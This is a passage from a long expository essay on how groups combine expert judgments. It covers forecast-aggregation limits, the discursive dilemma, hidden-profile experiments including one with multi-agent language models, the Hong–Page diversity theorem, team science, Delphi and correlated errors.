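If the only requirement is that each extra piece of evidence add no more than the one before, no rule for combining two experts' forecasts can guarantee more than half of the full gain from their combined evidence. For k experts, the limit is 1/k. Following one expert at random already guarantees that much. Suppose a coin toss decides whether both experts learn the full answer or each learns only one part of it. On average, the first expert's evidence provides half of the full gain and the second's provides the other half, so the requirement is met. But when each expert has only one part, both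 say 50%, and no rule can recover the answer from those forecasts.

Their stronger condition, projective substitutes, roughly requires that making one expert's evidence public never makes it harder for any group of experts to predict what another group believes. The engineers' case violates this condition. At first, each knows that the other will say 50%. Once the first engineer announces the bolt's thread, the second knows whether the nut fits, and the first can no longer predict what the second believes.

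Under projective substitutes, averaging two experts' estimates achieves at least 70.6% of the full gain, the most that any rule using only the estimates can guarantee. If the starting estimate is also known, multiplying the average's distance from it by about 1.29 raises the guarantee to 76.0%, also the best possible.

The proof that the average cannot be very bad uses a variant of the earlier error identity. If the experts' estimates differ a lot, averaging them removes a lot of error. If the estimates are close together, the condition implies that each expert already knows a fair share of what the two know jointly, so the estimates being averaged are already fairly good.

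The guarantees weaken as the number of experts grows, because each person may hold a smaller share of the evidence. With three experts, averaging guarantees 52% of the full gain and extremizing guarantees 60%. With seven, these fall to 25% and 31%. These are worst cases, and the results in the first three rows of the table above are all well above the minimum for two experts.

The best extremizing factor rises with the size of the group and approaches 1.73, the value that did well on the Metaculus questions. It stays that low because it is a compromise between forecasters having separate evidence and all having the same evidence, as in the example of the three who said 70%. The proof covers averages of estimates, but the Metaculus test applied the factor to log-odds. The test is evidence that 1.73 works in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee that it works for log-odds.

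### Voting on reasons instead of verdicts

The engineers could solve their problem by reporting threads instead of forecasts. Courts and committees have a similar choice between voting on a verdict and voting on the reasons for it. In List's example in *Collective Wisdom*, three judges decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Liability requires both that there was a valid contract and that the defendant's action breached it.

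| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority contradicts itself by accepting both conditions for liability and then rejecting liability. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The court clears the defendant if it votes only on liability (a conclusion-based procedure), but finds the defendant liable if it votes on each condition and derives the verdict from the results (a premise-based procedure).

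List also describes a historical case from the political theorist Jon Elster. In 1789 the French Constituent Assembly debated whether to have two legislative chambers. Reactionaries wanted to destabilise the regime and thought two chambers would stabilise it. Radicals wanted stability and thought two chambers would undermine it. Only the moderates both wanted stability and expected two chambers to provide it. Each of the moderates' premises had majority support, but the Assembly voted on the conclusion and rejected a second chamber.

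Replacing majority voting with another equal-handed rule does not remove the problem. As List, in *Group knowledge and group rationality*, explains, he and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can meet all of the following demands when the propositions are logically connected in this way:

- It accepts any combination of consistent individual opinions.
- It gives every member equal weight.
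- It treats every proposition in the same way.
- It always produces a complete and consistent set of group judgments.

The premise-based procedure does not treat all propositions equally. Whether that makes the group more accurate depends on which mistakes matter most. Suppose nine judges each have a 65% chance of being right about each condition, independently across judges and conditions.

| Who decides | Liable defendants found liable | Defendants with a valid contract but no breach cleared |
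|---|---|---|
| One judge | 42% | 77% |
| Nine judges, voting on the verdict | 32% | 97% |
| Nine judges, voting on each condition | 69% | 86% |

A judge who is right about each condition 65% of the time will find a liable defendant liable only 42% of the time (0.65 × 0.65), because that verdict requires being right about both. Since this is below 50%, Condorcet's theorem works in reverse, and a majority vote on the verdict is less accurate than a single judge. If the judges vote on each condition separately, their accuracy on each rises to 83%, which raises their accuracy on the verdict to 69%.

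Voting on the verdict is better at clearing defendants, partly because judges can reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. For example, a judge who wrongly believes there was no contract will clear a defendant who had one and kept to it. Hartmann and Sprenger (2012) compared procedures on the assumption that a group should get both its decision and its reasons right. The premise-based procedure did best in their model, although they note that it is not always easy to use.

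It can be hard to decide what counts as a premise. The choice is obvious in the contract case, but in other cases whoever chooses the premises may be able to determine the outcome. Members can also vote dishonestly. If the French Assembly had voted on premises, the reactionaries could have blocked a second chamber by pretending to believe that it would not bring stability. Voting on premises is safer when members want the right answer more than a particular result.

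### A specialist for each premise

Voting on premises also allows a group to divide the work. In List's distributed premise-based procedure, a different group of specialists judges each premise, and the conclusion is derived from their answers. This combines all three ways of using specialists, with routing to assign the premises, pooling to combine the judgments on each one, and composition to reach the conclusion.

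Combining the specialists' answers may produce a conclusion that none of them would have reached alone. If the court asked only Judge 2 about the contract and only Judge 3 about the breach, it would find the defendant liable, although both would have cleared the defendant. Asking Judge 1 about the contract and Judge 2 about the breach would give the opposite verdict, so getting the right verdict depends heavily on choosing the right specialist for each question.

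Dividing the group leaves fewer people to judge each premise, which reduces the benefit of pooling. List gives an example with twenty people and two premises, counting ties as failures. If everyone judges both premises and is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about each premise 75.5% of the time. If ten people specialise in each premise and this raises their individual accuracy to 70%, the majority in each half is right about its premise 85.0% of the time. Specialising therefore raises the chance of getting both premises right from 57% to 72%.

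Specialising does not have to make people much more accurate for the division to be worthwhile. The table shows how accurate they would have to become in a group of about fifty people who are each right 60% of the time without specialising.

| Number of premises | Specialists per premise | Accuracy needed, starting from 60% | Accuracy needed, starting from 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 63.9% | 83.2% |
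| 3 | 17 | 66.8% | 87.8% |
| 4 | 13 | 69.2% | 91.0% |

The last column shows that people who already do well need a bigger improvement from specialising to make up for splitting the group. A large group of them would be almost always right without specialising, so splitting it loses more accuracy. These figures assume that people err independently. If they tend to make the same mistakes, a large group is less accurate than this model implies, and splitting it loses less.

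When a conclusion depends on many premises, a group can often be wrong even if every specialist is good. Suppose a conclusion holds only if four premises are all true, and a different specialist judges each premise with 95% accuracy. If all four premises are true and the specialists err independently, the group reaches the right conclusion 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of the time. With ten premises this falls to 60%, and with twenty to 36%. To get all four premises right 95% of the time, each specialist would need to be right 98.7% of the time.

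Pooling can undo much of this loss. If three independent specialists vote on each of the four premises, the majority is right about each premise 99.3% of the time and about all four 97% of the time, but this takes twelve specialists instead of four. It also helps to know which premise is weakest. Raising one specialist's accuracy from 60% to 95% would improve the chain far more than perfecting the other three.

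### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

Separate groups of researchers can also publish different pieces of an answer without reading each other's work. Don Swanson, a professor of library science at the University of Chicago, found an example in 1986 involving Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold or emotional stress cuts off blood flow to the fingers. One group had studied changes in the blood that might relieve the condition, and another had found that fish oil causes similar changes. Nobody had suggested in print that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

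Clarivate's *Linking literatures* (1994) describes how Swanson searched. He started with Raynaud's disease and noticed that "blood" was an important subheading in articles about it. He then looked for things that affect the relevant blood characteristics, and fish oil stood out. He used a citation index, which records which articles cite which others, to check that the two literatures were not already connected. In *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected* (1987), Swanson compared 25 articles on fish oil with 34 on Raynaud's and set out the chain of reasoning that joined them.

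Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, call two literatures complementary if together they reveal something useful that is not apparent in either alone. The engineers' situation is similar, except that Swanson could read the articles themselves, so he had the equivalent of the two threads. A poll of experts in both fields on whether fish oil helps Raynaud's would probably have found that almost none of them knew.

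A clinical trial soon tested the idea. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports that researchers randomly assigned 32 patients to take fish oil or olive oil, without telling them which, and then exposed their hands to cold. After six weeks, the median time before an attack in the fish-oil group rose from 31 to 46.5 minutes. The benefit appeared only in patients with primary Raynaud's, which has no known underlying disease. Among those patients, cold no longer triggered an attack in 5 of the 11 who took fish oil, compared with 1 of the 9 who took olive oil.

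Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, cited an early report of this trial as support for his method, but the medical evidence is weaker than the citation suggests. With so few patients, even if fish oil had no effect, a simple comparison would show a difference in its favour at least as large as 5 in 11 versus 1 in 9 about one time in eight. *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine in the treatment of Raynaud's* (2009) reviewed 20 trials of various treatments, including three of fatty acids, and found no significant benefit from any of the nutritional supplements. It also rated most of the trials as poor quality, so it remains unclear whether fish oil helps.

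Swanson's method produced a plausible new hypothesis from published facts, which is useful even if the treatment turns out not to work. But each link in a chain of reasoning adds doubt. If there were an 80% chance that fish oil changes the blood in the right way and an independent 80% chance that such a change relieves Raynaud's, the chance that both are true would be only 64%. Swanson later linked magnesium deficiency to migraine through eleven intermediate factors, and by 1994 at least eight research groups had published supporting evidence. Eleven separate routes to the same conclusion are much less fragile than one, because the conclusion can still hold if some of them fail.

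Finding the right pieces may be harder than joining them. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* used software to rank possible links to Raynaud's by how many related topics they shared with it. Fish oil, Swanson's candidate, came 1,025th. Magnesium came 166th on the list for migraine, and a more sophisticated statistical measure ranked both even lower. The number of possible combinations also grows much faster than the number of facts, from 45 pairs for ten facts to about 50 million for ten thousand. Language models have read far more of these literatures than any person could, and a later section examines whether they can join facts from separate sources without being shown the connection.

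## Do interdisciplinary teams outperform their best members?

Swanson had to connect the fish-oil and Raynaud's literatures alone because he could not question the articles he read. Specialists on a team can question each other and exchange reasons as well as verdicts, so in principle they can combine their knowledge into new conclusions and not only pool their judgments. Psychologists have tested how often this happens by comparing groups with their best members.

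### Student teams and letter codes

In *A Realistic Test of Individual Versus Group Consensus Decision Making* (1989), Michaelsen, Watson and Black studied 222 teams of three to eight students on management courses. Each student took a multiple-choice test alone, and the team then took the same test together. Both scores counted towards the students' grades. The team outscored its best member in 97% of cases.

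Michaelsen and colleagues concluded that their teams had achieved an "assembly bonus", meaning they did better than any member, or any combination of the members' separate efforts, could have done. *Assembly Bonus Effect or Typical Group Performance?* (Tindale, Larson and colleagues, 1992) sets out the dispute that followed. Tindale and Larson used computer simulations and some new data to argue that an assembly bonus was highly unlikely and that the teams had done about as well as ordinary laboratory groups. Michaelsen's side replied that the simulation was incorrect, the new data were too limited and the claims about laboratory groups were inflated, but Tindale and Larson stood by their position.

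Beating the best member does not prove an assembly bonus, because a team could do that just by voting. Suppose five students each have a 75% chance of getting any question right, independently, on a test of 20 questions. On average, the top scorer would get about 86% and a majority vote would get about 90%. Michaelsen's teams also had the advantage of seeing every question for the second time.

Laughlin, Hatch and colleagues (2006), in *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems*, used a puzzle that nobody can answer at the start. A hidden code matches ten letters to the digits 0 to 9, and solvers try to work it out in as few trials as possible. On each trial, they propose an equation in letters, such as A + B = ?, and receive the answer in letters. They then guess part of the code and learn whether they are right.

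Groups of three, four and five did equally well, and all needed fewer trials than the best of the same number of people working alone. Pairs did no better than two people working separately, according to Scientific American. In *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*, Wiley and Jensen (2006) likewise found that groups of three beat the best of three individuals on arithmetic puzzles in which letters stand for digits.

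The larger groups in Laughlin's experiment also proposed more complex equations, which can reveal more of the code. For example, the ten digits add up to 45, so asking for the sum of all ten letters reveals which letters stand for 4 and 5 in a single trial. Only one person has to think of this trick, because the others can easily check that it works.

### Problems with recognisable answers

Psychologists call a problem demonstrable if someone who has the answer can prove it to the rest of the group. A well-known example uses four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on its other side. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people get this wrong but accept the answer once someone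 explains it.

Moshman and Geil (1998), in *Collaborative Reasoning*, gave this kind of problem to 32 students working alone and 20 groups of five or six. Of the individuals, 9% solved it, compared with 75% of the groups. If 9% of people can solve the problem alone, a group of that size has about a 40% chance of including one of them. The groups therefore seem to have beaten their expected union score, which voting cannot do. Only three students solved it alone, so the true share of solvers could be considerably higher, but the result is some of the better evidence that discussion can produce answers no member had beforehand.

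Groups do less well when they can disprove wrong answers but cannot prove the right one. In *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, groups of four trying to work out a rule from examples found it about as often as the second-best of four individuals, but matched the best individual at avoiding rules that the examples had already disproved. For example, the numbers 2, 4 and 8 disprove "all odd numbers" but fit both "doubling" and "increasing even numbers", so a member who favours the right rule cannot prove it.

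A 1932 experiment also suggests that catching errors is an important part of what groups do. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* reports that on two problems no group solved, most of the rejected suggestions were wrong, and the person who rejected a suggestion was usually not the one who had made it.

A group may give a weak member too much influence when nobody can prove an answer. In visual tasks described in *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, pairs gained from working together when both members saw about equally well, but did worse than their better member when their abilities differed. The doctors who pooled their diagnoses showed the same pattern, so talking does not necessarily make pooling work when abilities differ.

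### Hidden profiles

Expert panels usually face questions whose answers nobody can prove on the spot, such as which candidate to hire. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) tested whether groups can combine their knowledge on such questions. Groups of four students chose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, B and C had four of each, and the remaining facts were neutral.

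In one version, the researchers divided the facts so that each student saw a misleading selection. In the table below, each good and bad point of A and B has a number, to show which students knew which points.

| | Good points of A | Bad points of A | Good points of B | Bad points of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 1, 2 | 1–4 | 1–4 | 1 |
| Student 2 | 3, 4 | 1–4 | 1–4 | 2 |
| Student 3 | 5, 6 | 1–4 | 1–4 | 3 |
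| Student 4 | 7, 8 | 1–4 | 1–4 | 4 |
| The group together | 1–8 | 1–4 | 1–4 | 1–4 |

Each student saw more bad points than good ones for A, and the reverse for B. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because the best option is clear only when the members combine their facts. Each student needed to mention just two good points of A for the whole group to know all eight.

When every student had all the facts, 83% of groups chose A. When the facts were split, either as shown in the table or in a similar way that divided support between B and C, only 18% did, which is worse than choosing at random. In the table's version, support for B rose from 61% of students before the discussion to 75% afterwards, while support for A fell from 25% to 20%. The researchers had warned the students that other members might have different information.

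"Best" here means only that the facts favoured A, and students might reasonably have valued the facts differently. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes addressed this objection by giving every fact a fixed rating and paying people to choose the best candidate, but their groups still did worse than guessing.

Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 hidden-profile studies. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* (Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt, 2024) reports their finding that groups with split information were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups in which everyone had all the facts. This is probably an odds ratio. If so, when 80% of fully informed groups succeed (odds of 4 to 1), about 33% of groups with split information do (odds of 1 to 2). Success rates vary a good deal between tasks. In Sharika and colleagues' own experiment, 23 of 44 groups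 chose the best candidate for a university post.

### Why groups miss what their members know

Part of the explanation is probability. If each member who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact known to one member comes up 30% of the time, while a fact known to all four comes up 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴). Members also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer. Stasser and Titus call this biased sampling, and it makes the discussion repeat what most members already believe.

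Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1998), in *Diagnosing groups*, gave teams of three doctors two imaginary cases, telling all three some of the details and splitting the rest among them. The doctors were more likely to discuss the details they all knew, and brought them up earlier. This is a serious problem for interdisciplinary teams, whose main advantage is that each specialist knows something the others do not.

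The meta-analysis by Lu and colleagues also found that the quality of a group's decision correlated more strongly with the share of its unique facts that came up (0.56) than with the share of the discussion spent on unique facts (0.25). Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021) report both figures in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’*.

But sharing all the facts is often not enough. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt, in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, gave people a misleading selection of facts, then a written discussion containing all the facts. Hardly anyone found the best option. People who already have a preference seem to give too little weight to facts that contradict it.

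*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) separated these two problems in an experiment with 281 groups of five. Each group had ten minutes to choose one of three imaginary cities for a sporting event. Some groups had a facilitator, either a person or the language model GPT-4o, who encouraged everyone to share facts but had none to add. The table compares the choice the mentioned facts would have supported, if each counted equally, with the choice the group made.

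| Help given to the group | Facts mentioned favoured the best city | Group chose the best city |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 31% |
| A written reminder to share facts | 48% | 21% |
| A human facilitator | 47% | 30% |
| An AI facilitator | 63% | 23% |

Many groups never mentioned enough facts, and many others did but still chose the wrong city. The AI facilitator raised the number of facts mentioned by about three out of a possible 30, mainly by asking quiet members to speak. It did not improve the decisions, and the differences in the last column could easily be due to chance.

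Repetition may add to the problem. In *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert (2018) had people listen to recorded descriptions of possible flatmates, with some points repeated. The repetitions changed people's ratings even when they had been warned to ignore repetition. Facts that everyone on a team knows come up most often, so repetition may give them more influence without adding any evidence.

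Changing the order of the discussion can help. Nicholson and colleagues describe an experiment in which 40% of groups found the best option when they exchanged facts before saying which option they preferred, compared with 7% when they started with their preferences. Telling members who knows what also improved decisions, which is encouraging for interdisciplinary teams because their members usually know one another's specialities.

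Groups of AI models have similar difficulties. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tested groups of language models on 65 hidden-profile tasks. Across 15 models, groups with split information were right 30.1% of the time, while a single copy with all the facts was right 80.7% of the time. On three of the tasks, human groups scored 38.5% and 60.4% in the same two conditions. The models could use a fact once it came up, but they rarely asked what the others knew, and larger groups did worse. Simple discussion rules improved results substantially. Newer models now outperform those tested, so the size of the gap may have changed.

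### The Hong–Page theorem

If the most able people tend to know the same things, a team might do better to recruit people who think differently. Lu Hong and Scott Page argued for this with a computer model and a theorem in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). Page later summed up the result as "diversity trumps ability".

In the model, a problem is a ring of 2,000 positions, each with a random height that represents the quality of an answer. A problem solver is a list of three different numbers. A solver with the list 4, 12, 5 looks 4 positions ahead and moves there if it is higher, then does the same with 12 and 5. It repeats the list until none of the three numbers leads higher. In a group, each solver continues from where the previous one stopped, until nobody can improve on the answer.

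Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, repeated the experiment on 1,000 random rings, with numbers from 1 to 12. Groups of nine random solvers reached an average height of 94.82 out of 100, while groups of the nine best individual solvers reached 92.53. The random groups won 97.6% of the time. The best solvers on a ring tended to use the same few numbers, so they got stuck in the same places. On one ring, all nine had both 4 and 12 in their lists.

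The theorem is a separate result and rests on these main assumptions:

- No solver ever moves to a worse answer.
- No solver finds the best answer from every starting point.
- Whenever the group has not yet reached the best answer, at least one solver can improve on the current one.
- One type of solver is better on average than all the others.

"Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers" concludes that a large enough group of randomly chosen solvers will do better than a group of the same size made up of the best solvers from a larger pool.

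In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Thompson (2014) shows how little the theorem proves. Suppose there are six types of solver. A random group of 50 will almost certainly include all six, and the assumptions guarantee that all six together find the best answer. The best 50 from a pool of 10,000 will almost certainly be 50 copies of the best type, and the model assumes that copies do no better than one. The random group therefore wins because it contains the best type and all the others. Real employers cannot hire 50 copies of their best applicant, so the theorem gives them little guidance on whom to recruit.

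Thompson also found a counterexample to the original theorem, which fails if two answers can be equally good. Page replied in 2015 that an extra condition easily fixes this. Thompson also argued that randomness, not diversity, might explain the result of the computer experiment, because the groups with the most varied lists did worse than typical random groups. Grim and colleagues answer that other diverse groups regularly beat random ones. They also cite a 2017 reply in which Kuehn argues that the remaining criticisms do not much affect how political theorists use the result.

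Grim and colleagues raise a more important objection to using the model as an argument against experts. The heights on each ring are random, so success on one ring doesn't predict success on the next, and the "best" solvers are lucky rather than expert. When Grim and colleagues made nearby positions similar in height, some solvers did consistently well on new problems of the same kind, and groups of these experts usually beat more diverse groups. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* includes an "ability trumps diversity" theorem.

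Tests with people have given mixed results. According to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, an experiment supported Hong and Page's prediction when people guessed the number of marbles in a jar, but not when the same people solved a statistical problem.

The model also assumes that every solver can see which of two answers is better. This makes its problems demonstrable, like the letter codes. A team choosing between two diagnoses can't see which is better, so a member with the better answer may fail to persuade the others. The result is therefore most relevant to work that people can test as they go, such as designing an engine or writing software.

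### Teams in scientific research

Scientists increasingly work in teams. *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge* (Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi, 2007) analysed 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents. The average number of authors on a science or engineering paper rose from 1.9 in 1955 to 3.5 in 2000. By 2000, a team's paper was 6.3 times as likely as a single author's to receive at least 1,000 citations.

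The economist Benjamin Jones argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009) that as knowledge accumulates, each new researcher has more to learn before adding to it. Researchers respond by studying for longer and specialising more narrowly, which leaves them more dependent on colleagues. In line with this, Jones found that American inventors were getting their first patents later, changing fields less often and working in larger teams.

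Teams are also more likely to bring distant ideas together. *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2013) examined which journals were cited together in 17.9 million papers. Papers that drew mostly on conventional combinations but added a few unusual ones were the most successful. About 9% of them were among the most cited 5% in their field and year, nearly twice the normal rate. Teams were 38% more likely than single authors to add unusual combinations to familiar ones.

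Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology*, found that small teams produced more disruptive work, while large teams more often developed existing ideas. They studied more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects, and called a paper disruptive if later authors cited it without citing the sources it had built on. If 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite both it and its sources, and 20 cite only the sources, the disruption score is (60 − 20) / 100, or 0.4. The same researchers tended to produce less disruptive work when they moved to larger teams, so differences in who joins large and small teams don't fully explain the result.

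Citations measure how much other researchers use a piece of work, not whether it is correct. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable Publications Are Cited More Than Replicable Ones*, found that studies in leading journals received more citations if other researchers could not reproduce their results than if they could. Teams may also attract more citations because they have more money, more contacts or better researchers to begin with. None of the citation studies of teams compares a team with what its best member would have done alone. They are good evidence that teams produce influential research, but weak evidence that teams have better judgment.

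Forecasts test judgment more directly. In *Insights into the Accuracy of Social Scientists' Forecasts of Societal Change* (2023), the Forecasting Collaborative held two tournaments in which teams of social scientists predicted monthly changes in things such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias over a year. The first had 86 teams and the second had 120. On average, the teams were no more accurate than simple statistical models or the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public.

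Interdisciplinary teams, teams with expertise in the subject and teams that used simpler models all did better than other teams. But the researchers did not assign people to teams at random, so careful forecasters may have been more likely to seek colleagues from other fields. The Good Judgment Project's randomised comparison is stronger evidence that teamwork itself improves forecasts, though its teams were not chosen to combine different disciplines.

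### Structured discussion

Several methods are designed to keep the benefits of discussion while preventing early opinions from dominating it. The best known is Delphi, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Collins's *Improving deliberation* describes it as a series of rounds in which members give anonymous estimates, without meeting face to face, until they agree. Between rounds, an organiser usually shows them a summary of the group's answers, sometimes with reasons. Many versions instead stop after a few rounds and average the final estimates.

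Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, counted how often Delphi improved accuracy. It was more accurate than a simple pool of separate estimates in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. Against ordinary discussion groups, it was more accurate in five comparisons, less accurate in one and tied in two. These counts do not show how large the gains were. If members exchange only numbers, Delphi also fails in cases like the bolt and nut, however many rounds it runs.

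In estimate-discuss-estimate, members write down their own estimates, discuss their reasons, then privately make new estimates, which the organiser averages. In a 1973 experiment by Gustafson and colleagues, this method was more accurate than separate estimates, open discussion or Delphi. It may work because discussion makes members' own estimates more accurate, as Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt found in *Why groups perform better than individuals at quantitative judgment tasks*. A group can therefore improve even if it does not learn whom to trust most.

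*Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2018) tested a similar method on an audience of 5,180 people in Buenos Aires. People first worked alone to estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, then agreed on answers in groups of five. The average of four groups' answers, from 20 people, was more accurate than the average of the thousands of initial estimates. Because the groups deliberated separately, a persuasive mistake in one did not spread to the others.

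## How much do shared errors take away?

Specialists rarely work as separately as the groups in Buenos Aires did. They study the same textbooks, use the same data and read one another's work, so they often make the same mistakes. Pooling their judgments cannot cancel a mistake that they all make.

### The effective number of judges

Suppose n judges are equally accurate, each with an error variance of s², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r. The variance of their average follows in three steps:

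1. The variance of the sum of their errors is the n individual variances plus r × s² for each judge paired with each of the others. There are n(n − 1) such pairings.
2. The total is therefore ns² + n(n − 1)rs².
3. Dividing a sum by n divides its variance by n², so the average has a variance of s²(r + (1 − r)/n).

As the group grows, (1 − r)/n shrinks towards zero, but r stays the same. If each judge typically misses by 10 and r is 0.3, the average of ten judges typically misses by 6.1, compared with 3.2 if their errors were independent. Even with infinitely many judges, the average would typically miss by 5.5.

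The average of independent judges has a variance of s² divided by their number. The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges who would be as accurate as the correlated group:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

It can never exceed 1/r, however large the group.

| Correlation between errors | 2 judges | 5 judges | 10 judges | 100 judges | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
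| 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985), Clemen and Winkler calculated such limits for errors that follow a bell curve and called them "remarkably low".

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how many independent judges a real group is worth. If pooling cuts the typical error to a fraction f of an individual's, the group is worth 1/f² independent judges. In the comparison by Mannes, Soll and Larrick, averaging reduced the error by 37% in laboratory groups and by 21% among professional economists, equivalent to about 2.5 and 1.6 independent judges. In the larger test by Siqueira Neto and Fontanari, the group's error was about 20% and a random economist's about 22%, so about 35 economists were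 worth only about 1.2 independent judges. These estimates ignore differences in skill and treat surprises nobody could have predicted, such as a pandemic, as shared errors.

Correlation also makes weaker experts less useful. In the earlier example, expert A typically missed by 10 and expert B by 20, and giving B a weight of 20% improved on A alone because their errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for B is zero. Above 0.5 it is negative, because B's estimate is then most useful as a clue to the error that A shares. Negative weights are especially risky when the correlation is badly estimated. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, a 1991 paper, tries to explain intuitively Clemen and Winkler's formula for how much one more correlated expert adds.

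### A bias that everyone shares

Correlated errors may be too high on one question and too low on the next. A common bias pushes every judge in the same direction on every question, and no number of judges reduces it. If b is the bias, the expected squared error of the average is

b² + s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

With a bias of 5, a typical random miss of 10 and a correlation of 0.3, the expected squared error is 125 for one judge, 62 for ten and 55 for infinitely many. The bias contributes 25 to each figure. Unlike the other shared errors, it is easy to correct if the judges have a track record. Someone who knows that the judges usually guess 5 too high can subtract 5.

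A group can also become more consistent without becoming much more accurate. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the example of twelve evaluators whose personal biases have a correlation of 0.9 because they trained alike. Averaging their scores reduces those biases only as much as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators' scores would, but it cuts random noise by 71%. The pooled scores vary much less, which may make users overconfident in them.

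### Correlated votes

The political scientist Krishna Ladha extended Condorcet's jury theorem to correlated votes in the early 1990s and showed that a majority vote can still be right more often than the group's average member if the correlation is not too high. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a version of the theorem in which large crowds are "fallible but better than small groups".

When a group votes, its accuracy depends on more than the correlation between members' errors. For example, the members of two very large groups might each be right 80% of the time, with a correlation of 0.25 between any two members' errors. In the copying group, everyone repeats one member's answer on a quarter of the questions and answers independently on the rest. The other group answers the mix of four-fifths easy and one-fifth misleading questions described earlier.

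| | Majority vote | Union score |
|---|---|---|
| Copying group | 95% | 95% |
| Group facing misleading questions | 80% | almost 100% |

When the copying group fails, everyone has repeated the same wrong answer, so nobody has the right one. In the group facing misleading questions, somebody always has the right answer, but the majority rejects it whenever a question is misleading. (This second case breaks the premises of Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem, since a small group would do better than a large one.) Better ways of recognising the right answer could therefore help only the second group.

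### Why people make the same mistakes

Shared training is one cause of shared errors. Doctors who learned from the same textbook may all overlook a disease that it leaves out. Shared data can have the same effect, as when economists all rely on an official figure that the statistics office later revises. A shared theory can mislead a whole field if the world stops behaving as the theory predicts. Forecasters also have an incentive to agree with each other, because one who is wrong along with everyone else usually suffers less than one who is wrong alone.

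People also influence one another directly. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested this in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011) on 144 students in Zurich, in groups of twelve. The students estimated six quantities, such as the length of the Swiss–Italian border and the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006, and earned money for being close. They answered each question five times. Between rounds they saw either nothing, the group's average or everyone's estimates, depending on the question.

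When students saw other people's answers, their estimates moved much closer together and they became more confident, but the group's error did not fall significantly. The truth also tended to end up near the edge of the group's range of answers, so an outsider who took the agreement as a sign of accuracy would have been misled.

The error identity given earlier shows that if estimates move closer together and the group's error stays the same, the individuals' average squared error must fall. The students therefore benefited individually from seeing other answers, even though the group did not. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* reports a similar gain for individuals. In groups of six, the median person's error on a 100-point scale fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after one round of seeing other answers, and to 9.8 after a second.

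Later researchers disputed the claim that social influence does not help the group. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) calls the result surprising, because earlier research had found that showing people statistics or arguments from their group improved accuracy. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021), in *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, found that accuracy improved by a similar amount whether people saw all the estimates or only the average.

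*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation for the conflicting results. It reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect of social influence depended on how the first estimates were spread. When a few guesses were far too high, groups tended to do better if some members had more influence than others, but equal influence worked better when the estimates were closer to a bell curve.

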